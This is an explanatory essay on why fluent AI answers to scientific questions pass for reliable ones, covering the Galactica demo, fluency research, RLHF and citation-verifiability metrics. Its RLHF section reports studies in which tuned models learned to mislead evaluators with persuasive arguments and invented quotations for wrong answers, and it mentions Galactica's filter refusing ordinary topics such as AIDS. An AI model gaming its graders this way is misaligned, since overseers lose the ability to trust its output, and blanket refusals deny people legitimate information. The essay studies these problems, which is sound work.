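# Fluency, verifiability and signals of uncertainty in AI tools that answer scientific questions

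## What a scientific reference tool must tell its reader, and the Galactica case

A scientific reference tool answers questions about science. Encyclopedias and search engines have long done this, and language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece, now do much of it too. Their answers have high fluency, meaning that they are readable, coherent and natural, whether or not they are true. Verifiability is how easily a reader can check each statement against a source that the text identifies. A text can have either property without the other. Laboratory notes with a reference on every line are easy to check but hard to read, while a language model can write a polished paragraph about a drug trial that never took place.

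### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The program draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the text of a large corpus as probable as possible. It does this by increasing the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the actual token at each position in the corpus.

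No term in that sum measures truth. Andrew Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, pointed out that a model that makes up facts can still do well on this objective, which rewards text that sounds plausible. The objective can reward truth indirectly. If thousands of documents give the same boiling point for ethanol, the likely completion is also the correct one. But the likely completion may be false when the corpus contains little on the topic or the question rests on a false premise. The blog AI Weirdness gave Galactica, a model for science that Meta released in 2022, the opening of a sentence about FDA-approved medicinal uses for Bigfoot's toenail clippings. Galactica completed it with venous leg ulcers, neuropathic pain and psoriasis, which is quite a good guess at how such a sentence would continue in medical prose. Researchers call this a hallucination,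 meaning a false or invented statement or reference that a model presents as real.

In retrieval, a search component fetches documents from a collection and adds them to the model's input before the model writes, so that the model can paraphrase a passage instead of reconstructing a fact from its parameters. This helps most with rare and recent facts. It also lets the software link to documents known to exist, which removes the main cause of fabricated references (references to works that do not exist). The model can still misread the passage or cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support. The second error, called an unsupported citation, is harder to notice than a fabricated reference because the link works.

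### Three signals and two kinds of doubt

A tool can show a reader how far to rely on an answer in roughly three ways. It can cite a source, which leaves the checking to the reader and is useful only to the extent that the source supports the statement. Researchers measure this support with citation recall and citation precision. The tool can also add a confidence marker, which is a word, number or colour that indicates how likely a statement is to be right. A marker is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten statements marked "90 per cent sure" turn out to be true. Or the tool can abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the information, rather than refusing a topic on policy grounds.

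Designers of confidence markers can easily overlook the difference between evidence uncertainty, which is doubt in the science itself, and model uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the tool will report the science correctly. If six small trials tested whether a supplement shortens colds, and three found an effect and three did not, even a tool that reports this perfectly should sound unsure because the evidence is mixed. The News International's *Critics reject Meta-trained AI made to make scientific research easier* repeats an example of model uncertainty from the technology site CNET. When someone asked Galactica whether vaccines cause autism, its reply said no, then yes, then no again, although the science on that question is settled.

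A reader can respond to evidence uncertainty by waiting for better trials or deciding without them, and to model uncertainty by checking a textbook. A reader who sees only "moderate confidence" can't tell which to do. The two kinds of uncertainty can also compound. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* observed that published articles already lean towards certainty and positive results, so a model that learns from them picks up an assured tone about findings that may not replicate, then adds its own errors in the same tone.

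### Galactica's design and its citation tests

Galactica is an old model, but it remains the clearest case of a science tool that is very fluent and gives almost none of the signals just described. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with up to 120 billion parameters, which Meta AI trained on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific text. Some 48 million papers supplied 83 per cent of the tokens. Most of the rest came from code, reference works and databases of proteins and chemical compounds, and about one per cent came from filtered web pages. The team wanted to know whether a small, carefully chosen corpus would work as well as the much larger and largely unfiltered web crawls used to train rival models. On several tests it worked better. When asked for 434 well-known equations by name, the largest Galactica wrote 68.2 per cent correctly, against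 49.0 per cent for the version of GPT-3 then available.

In Galactica's training text, the team wrapped each reference in a pair of special markers, with the title of the cited work and an author's surname between them. A writer could then type the opening marker after a sentence to prompt the model to fill in a reference. The team also tried alphanumeric codes in place of titles. Titles gave better accuracy, but the smaller models hallucinated more with them. A title is ordinary text, so a model that can write a plausible sentence can also write a plausible title. Galactica did no retrieval because Taylor and colleagues wanted to see what the model could do with its parameters alone, though they acknowledged a strong case for adding retrieval later.

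Galactica's developers argued that science had relied for half a century on storing and retrieving documents, and that language models could replace this with something that combines and organises knowledge. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reported that the demo's website offered "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe".

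For references, the main evidence for the claim was a test of citation prediction on three sets of items. Each item in the first set paired a machine-learning method or dataset with the paper that introduced it. The second set did the same for concepts from other fields. The third used passages from real papers, each cut off just before a citation, and the task was to predict the work cited there. The team compared Galactica with a keyword search over titles, abstracts and snippets of citing text, and with two versions of a dense retriever, which turns the query and each paper into lists of numbers and finds the closest match. The team had tuned one retriever on 10 million examples from its own corpus.

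| Test set | Items | Galactica, 120 billion parameters | Best retrieval baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning concepts | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% (keyword search) |
| Concepts from other fields | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% (keyword search) |
| Citations in context | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% (tuned dense retriever) |

Galactica won by a wide margin on all three, and the result is clear even on the second, which has only 110 items. Each item has one expected paper, and only an exact match counts. This is harsh on the model, since an author could often have cited several works at the same spot, and a good alternative scores zero. The scoring is also lenient, because it treats all of Galactica's misses alike, whether the model returned a suitable paper, an irrelevant one or a title that nobody ever wrote. A retriever that misses still returns a real paper, because it can only pick from its index. The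 test therefore shows that the model had absorbed a great deal of the literature's citation habits, but not how often it fabricated references, which is what users of the demo most needed to know. The test also doesn't check whether the cited paper supports the sentence, which is part of full verifiability.

The same paper gave other reasons for caution. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models give truthful answers, the largest Galactica model scored 26 per cent. OPT, a general model from Meta, scored 21 per cent, but Taylor and colleagues still called Galactica's performance low and inferred that bad training data could not fully explain it. They also wrote that language models would need a layer of verification before being put into production.

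### Two days in November

Meta opened the Galactica demo to the public on 15 November 2022. Visitors could type a prompt and get a literature review, an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, announced in a tweet that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the tweet in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2022).

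Some of Galactica's output was silly, such as wiki articles on bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass. These articles got the attention but were probably the least harmful, since readers could easily tell they were false, while the dangerous output looked normal. Vice reported references that credited real researchers with nonexistent papers, and links to nonexistent code repositories. Academics writing for The Conversation asked Galactica about their own fields and got answers that used the right vocabulary but had the details wrong, such as mixing up the features of two related algorithms. The AI critic Gary Marcus said 85 per cent of the information in a generated article about him was false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022).

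Meta warned visitors to the Galactica site, in capital letters, never to follow a language model's advice without verification. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* quotes a further caution that the text might appear "very authentic and highly confident" and still be wrong. These warnings were accurate, but they applied equally to every sentence, so they didn't help readers tell the true sentences from the false ones. Readers who heeded them had to check everything, using references that might not lead to a real source.

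The demo did decline some requests. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer scientist, got no results for queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of an automatic content filter. These were crude refusals on policy grounds. The demo blocked AIDS, which has an enormous biomedical literature, but allowed a query about crushed glass. A rule of abstaining when evidence is lacking would have allowed the AIDS query and declined the one about crushed glass.

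On Thursday, 17 November, Meta paused the demo and left the models available to researchers.

### The charge and the defence

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked Galactica about things he knew and wrote that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", a criticism people still quote. According to The Decoder, he expected Galactica's text to end up in real submissions, where it would be hard to detect. Researchers would then be cited for papers they never wrote, and later authors would copy those citations. He thought a warning on the website was insufficient because people who read the text elsewhere would not see it.

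Black's evidence was a handful of prompts from one expert, so "all cases" is not an estimate of the error rate. His argument requires only some errors that a non-expert cannot see, not a high error rate. His examples and those from The Conversation are enough to establish that such errors occurred.

LeCun answered that critics had misunderstood what Galactica was. ActuIA reported that he compared it to driver assistance, which makes driving easier but doesn't replace the driver. In a comment under Gelman's post, he called it a "super predictive keyboard" that guesses what an author is about to type, including references. He thought that critics had greatly overestimated the risks and that most of them had never tried the tool, and he compared complaints about prompts on crushed glass to demanding a ban on kitchen knives. Gelman replied in Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social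 Science that anyone who invites the public to find weaknesses should expect strange prompts. He added that the launch tweet had given him the impression that Galactica writes the whole paper.

The keyboard defence has some merit. An author who knows her field can recognise the right reference among the suggestions and discard the others, so suggestions that are correct a third of the time are more useful to her than a search that is correct a twelfth of the time. A student who asks for a literature review, which the demo offered, can't recognise which references are right. The Conversation article concluded that if only an expert can check a summary, the tool has no use as an explainer. Black went further and denied that it was useful even as a writing aid, but his few experiments do not really show that.

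### What Meta's researchers said later

A year later, Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had been a research project with a low-key release. That description is hard to reconcile with LeCun's tweet or the website's language about the universe. Pineau said the gap between what people expected and where the research stood "was too big", and conceded that Meta had misjudged those expectations and had published no guide to responsible use. She also said Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text, but the article gives no figures.

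Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, was blunter in a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He wrote that an overstretched team of eight had released a base model "without checks". They had trusted that people would accept its flaws, given four disclaimers about hallucination. They had released it partly to learn what scientists would ask such a model.

He gave the AI researcher Nathan Lambert a more technical explanation in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. The team had raised the "temperature" to 0.7 for the demo, which improved the prose but made the citations worse. Temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Near zero, it almost always picks the most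 likely token. If the model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.7 means the first is picked about 69 per cent of the time and one of the others nearly one time in three. This adds variety to running prose, where several continuations may work equally well, but in the middle of a title it can produce a citation to a paper that does not exist.

Here a designer traded verifiability for fluency with a single setting, and Taylor concluded that generated citations had failed more because of their implementation than because of the idea itself. That seems half right. A lower temperature would presumably have prevented some of the invented citations, but it could not have made the model more accurate than it was in its own published test, where close to two thirds of the in-context citations missed the expected paper. Taylor also recalled that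 when Galactica lacked a specific paper to cite, it would sometimes cite a general review instead. Some trace of the model's uncertainty therefore reached the page, but no reader could have recognised it, because a reference to a review looks like any other reference.

Accounts differ on why the demo came down. LeCun wrote that the team, distraught at the reaction, made the decision itself. Pineau said the reason was that people should not be misled into using it. Taylor told Lambert that he was unsure whether he could discuss the true reasons, and that they would astonish people.

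### ChatGPT, two weeks later

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after the pause. It too gave eloquent, confident answers that were sometimes false, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement. According to VentureBeat, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months.

ChatGPT's success shows that people will adopt a fluent tool in enormous numbers even when they know, or could know, that it makes things up. Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a tool is reliable, and hallucination alone can't explain why Galactica failed. One could also read ChatGPT's success as a vindication of LeCun, since the public tolerated the same fault, but it doesn't establish that. The two launches differed in too many ways for anyone to separate the possible explanations. Ng pointed to widespread distrust of Meta and guessed that a lesser-known or more trusted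 company would have had more leeway. Taylor agreed about Meta's reputation and gave much of the credit for ChatGPT's success to the chat interface. Lambert recalled that Galactica could write a poem about a sad goldfish, but only if the user typed the request as a document heading.

The comparison with ChatGPT has little bearing on Black's charge, which concerned scientific text and what happens to it afterwards. ChatGPT was released as a general assistant, and false references don't matter to someone who wants a poem. Taylor doubted that a better model would have saved Galactica, because people compared it with search, where factual accuracy matters most. When a search engine returns the wrong paper, it is still a paper that someone wrote.

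## Why fluent text passes for reliable text

### What fluency is good for

Fluent prose is useful in a reference tool because people learn little from text they struggle to read, however good its sources. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* summarises an experiment in which Song and Schwarz gave people exercise instructions and recipes in a clear or an unclear font. Readers of the unclear font expected the task to take more time and skill, and were less willing to do it. This is weak evidence about prose, since the experiment tested fonts rather than writing styles, but few people would dispute that readable text is more useful. Fluency helps readers only when the content is true, because clear writing spreads false claims as efficiently as true ones.

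Clear writing can also make errors easier to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience whether programs written by a language model were correct. The students could easily find the mistake in one program because it was split into small functions, one of which was wrong. After further training, the model produced another wrong solution to the same problem, this time with tangled nested loops. The students couldn't follow it, so they ran a few tests, all of which it passed. Clarity helped with the first program because it laid out its steps and the students knew how to follow them. Readers can't check a drug's half-life this way when a sentence states only the figure.

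An expert can check a generated draft. *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) suggested that generated text could give scientists an outline to edit, provided they reviewed it carefully, and could help those who publish in a second language. The benefit to second-language writers seems to be large. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 43 to 89 per cent more preprints after they began using language models, depending on the archive, compared with 24 to 46 per cent more for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. As with Galactica's suggested references, the benefit depends on the author knowing enough to correct the draft.

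### Ease of reading and judged truth

Psychologists call the ease a person feels when taking something in processing fluency. It is part of the reader's experience, though well-made text tends to produce it. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) explain in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that repetition, rhyme and strong visual contrast all increase fluency and make people more inclined to judge a statement true. For example, people rated "birds of a feather flock together" as more accurate than a version that ended in "conjointly".

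The classic test of the idea varied only how easy the statements were to read. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. They appeared on a white screen in either highly visible colours (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. Colour has no bearing on geography, so the ease of reading must have shifted their answers. The shift was small, with a standardised effect of about 0.13, compared with about 0.49 for repetition across 70 studies.

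Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, tested text closer to what a science tool produces. They gave 81 lay readers short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others were polished fabrications with details such as a fictional Hua dynasty and an invented molecule called theanine-B. On a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual), readers who saw only the text gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the accurate summaries 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. One participant explained that the texts "sound believable and well written".

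The experiment shows that these readers failed to tell true summaries from false ones, but it can't show that fluency was the reason, because nobody read a clumsy version. Also, in the condition without labels, the accurate summary was always the one on quantum computing, and the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. If people are warier of quantum computing, that would hide some ability to tell true from false.

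*Lost Before Translation* (2026) varied the wording by showing readers either an original text or the version that emerged after about a hundred passes from one AI model to another. Readers rated the later version as more credible whether the original was hedged or assertive, but their intentions to act on the text did not rise in proportion. The result for hedged text is worrying for science because hedges often express uncertainty in the evidence, and here removing them made the text more believable.

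### When good prose was evidence

Relying on fluency can be reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach used Bayes' theorem to analyse this habit for statements that feel easy because a person has come across them before. If true and false statements become familiar equally readily, a familiar statement is more likely to be true than false exactly when most of the statements the person has come across are true. Even then, the gain is modest. If 90 per cent of familiar statements are true, and people accept 60 per cent of them and reject the rest, they will be right 58 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If only 10 per cent are true, they will be right 42 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

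Good scientific prose used to carry a further kind of information, because it was costly to produce. A person who could write a coherent page on enzyme kinetics had usually studied enzyme kinetics. The value of such a signal depends on how much more often it accompanies sound work than unsound work:

odds of being sound, given good prose = prior odds × P(good prose | sound) ÷ P(good prose | unsound)

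If half the manuscripts in a field are sound, and 80 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the others are well written, good prose raises the chance that a manuscript is sound from 50 to 67 per cent. Once every author has a language model, nearly all manuscripts are well written, whether or not they are sound, and the chance that a well-written one is sound falls back towards 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe the same change using the economic idea of signalling, in which a signal is trustworthy only while it is hard to fake.

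Kusumegi and colleagues used a statistical detector to estimate which preprints in three archives from 2023 to mid-2024 were written with help from a language model. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among preprints written without such help, but a lower chance among those written with it. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The detector worked from abstracts and surely missed authors who edited heavily, publication is a rough measure of quality, and these associations don't establish causation. But the pattern appeared in all three archives, and it is what we would expect if weak papers can now sound like strong ones.

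"Complex" here means having long sentences and long words, which most people would not call readable. *Comparative analysis of text readability and writing styles* found that generated abstracts were harder to read than human ones on the Flesch scale, with median scores of 11.5 and 17.0 (higher is easier). But in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing*, human evaluators of 69 abstracts gave the generated ones higher scores, particularly for clarity and coherence, probably because the orderly structure outweighs the long words. Language models can therefore write text that both reads easily, which persuades lay readers, and sounds technical, which impresses referees.

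Readers can learn to discount fluency. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which easy-to-read statements were consistently false during training, and participants began to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants found the AI text more readable than the human text in about 70 per cent of pairs, yet tended to assume that the more readable text was human. Those who received feedback on their guesses made this mistake less. Someone who asks a tool about an unfamiliar drug rarely gets such feedback soon enough to connect it with the prose.

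### Telling generated abstracts from real ones

Scientists who recognise generated text can read it with suspicion, and in late 2022 they often could recognise it. Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the titles of 50 papers from leading medical journals and asked for an abstract of each. Four members of the research team then read a mixture of real and generated abstracts without knowing which was which. They correctly identified 68 per cent of the generated ones and wrongly flagged 14 per cent of the real ones. ChatGPT had no data to work from, so every result was invented, including those in the 16 generated abstracts that the readers missed. The inventions were plausible, with large patient groups in studies of common diseases and small groups in studies of rare ones. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (Cheng, Tsai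 and colleagues, 2023), eight experts did better, judging authorship correctly 84 to 100 per cent of the time. Three of the 30 ChatGPT abstracts in that study had wrong conclusions.

For *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write abstracts for 15 published urology studies from the papers' text. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. They correctly identified 49.3 per cent of the generated abstracts and 62.4 per cent of the human ones. Claude's were the hardest to spot, at 40.0 per cent. The urologists' confidence was no guide to their accuracy, since the judgments they rated four out of five for confidence were right 49.8 per cent of the time. They also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Hack and colleagues cite similar results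 from elsewhere, including 44.7 per cent overall accuracy in otolaryngology and exactly 50 per cent in an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*.

The fall from 68 to 49 per cent does not establish a trend, because the tasks differed. The newer models were given the real paper and told to use only its numbers, so a urologist who took their abstract for a human's had not necessarily been misled about the paper's findings. More relevant here, credibility ratings did not differ between human and machine abstracts. Readers who aren't told who wrote a text, and who find both kinds equally credible, need something other than style to alert them to errors.

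### How training on preferences can reward style

Next-token prediction already favours plausible text. Most chat models then go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can strengthen the tendency. People first compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

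P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

and training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a drug's side effects. Answer A is correct and hedged, while answer B is wrong but confident and full of figures. If 60 per cent of raters pick B, the reward model is trained to score B about 0.4 higher, and tuning moves the language model towards answers like B. No step checks either answer against a source. When raters notice errors, the same procedure makes the model more accurate.

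*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark specific faults in model outputs and another rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, which also creates an incentive against abstaining. Factual errors lowered it much less. The team then used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. The team found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but crowdworkers thought the cautious answers had more.

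Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this is harder to interpret because good answers may tend to be assertive. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the people who checked them had also designed the experiment. Still, a rater who marks cautious text down for errors it doesn't contain wrongly trains the reward model to penalise caution.

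Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small models, of about seven billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program. They didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All evaluator errors, before → after RLHF |
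|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After tuning, approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while their correctness barely changed. Its arguments for wrong answers had become more convincing. Before tuning, the model might start by defending one option and end by defending the other, which gave the error away. Afterwards it stayed consistent, which made its text more fluent but removed that warning. In one case it backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator wrote: "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

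### What better grading changes

The same team rewarded other models for being correct instead of for pleasing a judge. Correctness improved, and evaluators' rate of accepting wrong outputs rose far less than under the human-like rewards. On the reading questions, the explanations became unconvincing, and evaluators reasonably said more often that they were unsure. On the programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. So the harm comes largely from the reward, and RLHF doesn't have to cause it.

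Better raters should help too. Hosking and colleagues recommend training annotators and paying them for accuracy, and their own careful checking caught errors that crowdworkers missed. They also found that Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive than Llama 2 at the same quality rating. But careful rating alone may not be enough. The first row of the table comes from a reward model trained on judgments from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points. A reward model copies its raters' judgments imperfectly, and tuning can exploit the imperfections even when the raters were careful.

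All these models are old and most were small, so the percentages can't be applied to current products. Wen and colleagues could reward correctness because their reading questions had agreed answers and their programs had full sets of tests. Many scientific questions have neither, so whatever the model, a grader must compare each statement with the literature.

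## How verifiability is defined and measured

### When a source supports a statement

To compare a statement with the literature, a grader needs a rule for deciding when a source supports it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides a rule that much of the later work uses. A statement s is "attributable to identified sources" if the system provides some passages P and an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose a tool writes that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cites a passage that gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. The statement is attributable even though the passage doesn't mention his age, because a reader can calculate it from the two dates.

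The reader must also be able to tell what the statement means. "He was 25 years old" can pass if the conversation makes clear who "he" is and when he was that age. Otherwise it fails before anyone checks the source. A statement also fails if it leaves out important context or changes even a small detail, so a study of mice would not support the unqualified statement "this drug shrinks tumours".

People can apply the rule fairly consistently. Rashkin and colleagues trained nine annotators to judge the output of several models, and pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on support 88 to 92 per cent of the time. Two of the researchers also rated 100 examples, and the annotators agreed with them less often, 78 per cent of the time on one task and 86 per cent on another. The researchers were usually stricter. Many disputes were about names, such as whether a passage that mentions "Adams" is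 about the John Adams in the answer.

The rule favours text copied from the source. When the team applied it to summaries of news articles, a program that lifted whole sentences from the article passed 99 per cent of the time, while the journalists' summaries passed 54 per cent. A summary that adds a fact from outside the article fails, even if the fact is true.

### Citation recall and citation precision

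Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this rule into two scores for a whole answer:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need support

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone. Every statement about the outside world needs support, even an obvious one such as "The Pope is Catholic". A tool's remarks about itself and its questions to the user are exempt.

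Here is an invented answer about a drug, with five sentences and six citations, A to F.

| Sentence | What the citations support | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | A: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It also lowers cholesterol and improves sleep. | B: cholesterol only; C: sleep only | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
| The benefits last at least a year. | D: none of it (a twelve-week trial) | No | 0 of 1 |
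| It is safe during pregnancy. | No citation | No | None given |
| One patient in ten gets headaches. | E: all of it; F: headaches, but no rate | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. Citation precision is (2 + 2) ÷ 6, or 67 per cent. Source F adds nothing to the numerator for precision because source E alone fully supports the statement that cites both.

Either score is easy to raise by itself. A tool that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. One that cited a the correct source for one sentence out of five and left the rest uncited would have perfect precision but only 20 per cent recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is 63 per cent here. The scores also depend on how a grader divides the text. Liu and colleagues graded whole sentences, so a sentence with one unsupported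 detail among four counts the same as a sentence with no support.

### The 2023 audit

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations. The questions came from sources such as Google searches, Reddit and the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four screened crowdworkers rated each answer's fluency and helpfulness from 1 to 5, then judged its statements and citations.

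| Search engine | Fluency | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

The answers read well, but about half of their statements lacked full support and a quarter of their citations failed. One answer said that the James Webb Space Telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and cited a NASA page announcing that Webb had confirmed its first exoplanet. YouChat scored highest for fluency and helpfulness but had the worst citations on both measures. It lowers the average recall considerably, since the other three average 65 per cent. The audit tested early 2023 versions that have since been superseded, and few of its questions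 were scientific, but it still shows clearly that an answer can be fluent without being verifiable.

In the audit, perceived utility and citation precision had a correlation of −0.96. This correlation is based on only four data points, one average for each search engine, and the utility averages span only 0.28 of a point. The search engines also differ in many other ways, any of which could have produced the pattern.

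Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying. A web page will nearly always support a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately. Across the four systems, closer copying correlated with higher precision (0.80), though this too rests on four data points. The explanation is plausible, given how well the sentence-copying program did under the attribution rule, but the audit can't confirm it.

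### A proposal for auditing each claim

Neither recall nor precision detects selective citation. In the earlier example of the supplement for colds, three trials found an effect and three did not. An answer that describes only the three positive trials, and cites them correctly, scores 100 per cent on both measures.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose four measures that go further. These are meant for deep research agents, programs that search the literature in many steps and write a long report. The agent would store a graph that connects each claim to the reasoning steps and source passages behind it. It would also label the connections with relations such as "supports" or "contradicts".

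| Measure | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |
| Provenance soundness | cited claim–source pairs in which the source implies the claim strongly enough ÷ all cited pairs | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Contradiction transparency | conflicts between sources that the agent reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources | 0 ÷ 2 = 0 |
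| Audit effort | minutes an expert needs to check a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample | (2 + 3 + 10) ÷ 3 = 5 minutes |

Rasheed and colleagues give no figure for audit effort, so the times in that example are invented. The other examples are theirs and describe an imaginary agent that draws three claims from four sources on whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. To measure soundness, a program scores how strongly the source implies the claim, from 0 to 1. In the example, a source-claim pair passes if it scores above 0.5.

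The paper proposes these measures but reports no test of them on a real agent. Its example is also inconsistent. A caption describes the value of 0.25 as one valid citation out of four, while the main text describes it as one traceable claim out of four, although there are only three claims. The formula for contradiction transparency counts conflicts between two sources, but the example counts conflicts between a source and a claim.

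The measures have other problems. Provenance soundness scores each citation alone, so in the drug answer above, sources B and C would each fall below any demanding threshold, even though together they support the whole sentence. Contradiction transparency works for the cold remedy if the agent finds all six trials. Each of the three positive trials conflicts with each of the three negative ones, which makes nine conflicts, and an agent that reports none of them scores 0 ÷ 9. But if the agent's search returned only the positive trials, its sources contain no conflicts, and the score is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. The measure therefore rewards agents for reporting disagreement among the papers they found, but doesn't assess whether they searched properly.

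Audit effort may be the most useful of the four measures because it is the only one that records how long checking takes, but it takes the most work to collect. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as an easier substitute, but nobody has shown that this count predicts how long an expert would take to check the claim.

### Checking that a quotation exists

Part of checking an answer against its source needs no judgment. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tests models on 6,211 questions about 494 open-access papers and requires them to back their claims with quotations from the paper. A program standardizes the broken words, joined letters and curly quotation marks that appear when software extracts text from a PDF, then searches the paper's text for each quotation. The developers considered comparing quotations with the paper by meaning instead,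 but rejected this because an invented quotation on the right topic would pass.

They ran eight models on 100 of the questions. Depending on the model, the program found between 70.0 and 84.5 per cent of the quotations in the paper. Some of the rest may be honest paraphrases or casualties of the PDF software, so they are not all inventions. A language model that graded the same answers for factual accuracy gave every system between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, and so barely separated them. (ResearchQA also reports a "citation precision", but this is the share of quotations that match passages its dataset lists as relevant, which is not what Liu and colleagues mean by the term.)

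*ResearchQA* also shows how much a score can depend on its definition. Some of its questions have a false premise, for example by asking about the placebo arm of a study that had none. At first, a model got credit only if it cited passages from a prepared list. When the developers began accepting any genuine passage, scores rose by about 65 points, although the models' behaviour had not changed. Under the new rule, a model that accepts the false premise can still get full marks by quoting real but irrelevant sentences. The benchmark is also limited because a Gemini model wrote the questions and expected answers, no outside experts validated them, and each question concerns a single paper.

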